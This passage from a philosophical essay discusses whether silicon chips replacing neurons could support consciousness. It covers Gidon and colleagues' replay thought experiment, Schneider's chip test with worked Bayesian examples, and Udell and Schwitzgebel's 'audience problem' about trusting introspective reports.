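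He looks for something chemical signals between neurons might contribute. One candidate is inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but he admits that some electrical synapses inhibit too. Another is learning, which in biological brains requires chemical synapses. He concludes that if biology is crucial, finding out why will take a breakthrough.

The blogger asked what the missing mechanism would be. If the chemistry affects experience through the signals we already know about, anything that sends the same signals should work equally well. One reader suggested that neurotransmitters might play a key role in consciousness, because psychedelic drugs are structurally similar to them and dramatically alter perception. The blogger replied that the drugs work by changing how neurons fire.

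Block needn't accept these terms. He thinks a patient like Joe is possible, so he doesn't expect the crucial chemistry to be detectable through function. But then it is hard to see why anyone should suspect the neurotransmitters in particular, since a neuron has many other properties that make no difference to what it does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also rejects the idea that complex computation can produce consciousness. Gardels (2026) sums up his view in the title of an article about his work, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. On that view, a chip could send all the right signals and still not produce consciousness, because it isn't alive. Seth and Block deny that an isomorph must have the same experiences, so Chalmers can't answer them by pointing out that his principle is conditional. He has to rely on the cases of Joe and the patient with the switch.

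### The same firing without the same organization

Gidon and colleagues describe a brain that keeps its living neurons and their firing but loses its organization. In their thought experiment, scientists record every neuron in a woman's brain while she looks at a green light and presses a button to say that she sees it. Suppose instead that she has a headache and says that her head is throbbing. The scientists then do the following:

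1. They play the recording back, forcing each neuron through the same voltages as before and overriding anything that it receives from other cells. The woman says again that her head is throbbing.
2. While the recording plays, they use light to block every synapse, so that no neuron in her brain can affect another. Each neuron fires exactly as it did before, because the recording already determined when it would fire.
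3. They cut out part of her brain, keep it alive in a dish, and play the recording to both parts. They can go on dividing the brain until every neuron is somewhere different.

Gidon and colleagues ask at each step whether the woman still has the experience. If firing is enough for the experience, then neurons scattered across the world could together produce a headache. If that is absurd, something other than firing matters, and one has to decide at which step her headache ended.

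The toy machine that rings after two presses of a button shows what the woman's brain lost at the first step. An electrician records the positions of components A and B while somebody presses the button twice, then uses motors to move them through the same positions. The bell rings as before, but the motors have disabled the rules that originally produced this sequence. The bell would now ring even if nobody pressed the button, and B would go up whether or not A did.

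The brain with chips and the brain with the recording therefore keep different things.

| | Pattern of firing | Parts affect one another as before | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobotPete | kept, in chips | yes | no |
| Recording, synapses working | kept | no | yes |
| Recording, synapses blocked | kept | no | yes |
| Recording, neurons scattered | kept | no | yes |

Organizational invariance does not apply to the woman during the replay, because she is no longer an isomorph of her former self. The incorrigibility thesis may not apply to her either. She looks as if she is in pain, but her complaint no longer depends on anything that is happening to her. If someone gave her an effective painkiller and asked whether her head was better, she would keep producing the recorded words. If judging depends on organization, she isn't judging that she is in pain, however sincere she sounds,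 and so in that sense it doesn't seem to her that she is.

The case is more awkward for the biological theory that Mogensen describes, on which a headache is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, because the replay preserves both the pattern and the tissue. A defender of the theory could say that the neurons must also cause one another's activity, which would make both organization and biology necessary for pain. Or she could say that the headache continues through the first step and ends when the light blocks the synapses, because pain depends on the chemistry there. Gidon and colleagues point out that this second answer gives synaptic chemistry a central role in consciousness, a possibility Block has been investigating. It also implies that the light ends the pain without changing when any neuron fires.

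### Schneider's chip test

Schneider's chip test is based on the idea that, if nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether chips support experience, a patient with some of them might be able to report what happens. In a 2016 reply to Schwitzgebel, Schneider sets the test in 2045 at I,Brain, a company that replaces ageing brains with microchips, part by part. The patient is awake when surgeons replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If the patient loses something, such as a portion of the visual field, they will probably notice and say so.

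One failure would prove little, since the engineers may have made a bad chip. If they tried for years and never made a chip that worked, Schneider says, perhaps we should conclude that the material doesn't give rise to consciousness. If the chips work, the material can in principle support consciousness, but a particular machine made of it might still lack the right organization. A successful test on a patient with a headache would therefore not show that a robot servant with a damaged ankle feels anything.

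*Artificial You*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Schneider's 2019 book, describes the implant as "meant to be functionally isomorphic" to the tissue it replaces. If the chip were perfectly isomorphic, the test would be useless, because the chip would send every signal that the old tissue would have sent. Like the patient with Chalmers's switch, the patient would have to report no change, whether her headache was still an 8 or had gone.

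Suppose that you think there is a 30 per cent chance that chips of this kind support pain. A patient with a perfect chip tells you that her headache feels the same. She was certain to say this if the chips support pain, and equally certain to say it if they don't. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that they support pain is now

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

and you have learned nothing.

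Schneider doesn't expect perfect chips. She thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that they will be isomorphs, since real ones may be faster than the tissue they replace or may copy it badly. With an imperfect chip the patient might report a change, so her answer could carry some information. Say that she has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a change if the material supports pain, because of ordinary defects, and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. If she then reports no change, the probability that the material is suitable rises from 30 per cent to

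(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the difference between the 10 and the 50. The two differ only if a chip that fails to support pain is also more likely to send the wrong signals.

Schneider and Mandik think a loss of consciousness would be noticeable, because brain injuries that remove some aspect of consciousness show in what patients say or do. They add that if engineers altered the chip to hide the loss, it would no longer be a true isomorph, because the original tissue did nothing to hide such a loss.

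But damaged tissue affects what patients say because it stops sending its usual signals. A chip that still sends them has nothing to hide.

### What a faulty chip could reveal

An imperfect chip could still help show how closely engineers need to copy a neuron. Suppose they build chips that reproduce all of a cell's spikes but release no nitric oxide, and use them to replace the cells involved in a patient's headache. She reports that the headache has changed from a throb to a dull ache. When the engineers add a source of nitric oxide, she reports that the throbbing is back. They would then have good evidence that nitric oxide affects what people say about pain, and probably what they judge about it.

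Such a discovery would bear directly on whether a silicon isomorph is possible. If every design failed in some such way, Schneider and Mandik would count that as some evidence, though not proof, that silicon can't support consciousness. But it would primarily be evidence that silicon can't perform a neuron's functions. It wouldn't refute Chalmers's principle, since none of the patients would have been an isomorph.

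A report of loss can mislead in another way. One reader of Schneider's reply imagined using part of a friend's brain as the implant. The tissue might be capable of consciousness even if the patient gained no experience from it. If so, a patient's report that her headache has gone would show only that she no longer feels it, not that the implant is incapable of consciousness. Schwitzgebel agreed but doubted that this invalidated the test.

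### Who would believe the result?

Schneider considers chips that would fool their owners, which she calls "sham qualia chips". She grants that somebody could make one, but thinks it would take a lot of extra work. In her view, researchers would look for a genuine substitute first, and if they resorted to a sham, they would know it was one. She proposes a global ban on such chips.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that the patient can be misled without anyone intending it. If chips don't support experience, even an honest attempt to copy the tissue's signals will mislead the patient's introspection, as Joe's chips misled his.

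Udell and Schwitzgebel's main criticism of the proposed chip test is that people who doubt the introspective reports of a fully silicon patient have no good reason to trust those of a partly silicon one. They call this an "audience problem" and argue that it arises on any view of introspection. Schwitzgebel later made the same criticism of Chalmers.

Some philosophers think a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, as Chalmers's direct phenomenal beliefs do. On this view, a silicon patient without a headache can't introspect one and only talks as if he does. The doubter then can't tell from what a patient with half as many chips says whether he is introspecting or only talking as if he is. Other philosophers think introspection is a fallible way of gathering information about one's mind. On that view, the doubter must worry that the chips have distorted the patient's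 introspection, for the reasons Schwitzgebel gave in Joe's case.

Schneider's best answer is that the doubts should be weakest when the replacement begins. A patient with one small implant has an almost entirely natural brain, and we normally trust such people when they report headaches. If silicon can't support pain, and the surgeons start with the cells her headache depends on, the headache should stop while her reports are still reliable. Udell and Schwitzgebel concede that an early loss would ease their worry, but they see no good reason to assume the loss would come early.

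Starting with the right cells would deal with that doubt, but it would not make the patient's reports more reliable. Her introspection may work perfectly and still depend on what the implant sends it. Similarly, a pilot with excellent eyesight will read the dial correctly but be wrong about her altitude if somebody has replaced the altimeter with a dial that always shows the expected height.

Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for the test. A copy of a whole brain, installed all at once, might behave correctly but work differently inside, for instance by passing signals only forwards where the brain also passes them back. Some theories, such as integrated information theory, hold that consciousness depends on this kind of structure. Replacing the brain piece by piece could expose the difference, because each new part has to work with the natural tissue around it. If what a patient said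 didn't change, that would be evidence that the chips had preserved the organization of her brain. It would also support Mandik's claim that surgeons can turn somebody into a silicon isomorph who still judges that her head hurts. The test can't settle the part of his argument about whether that judgment would be right.
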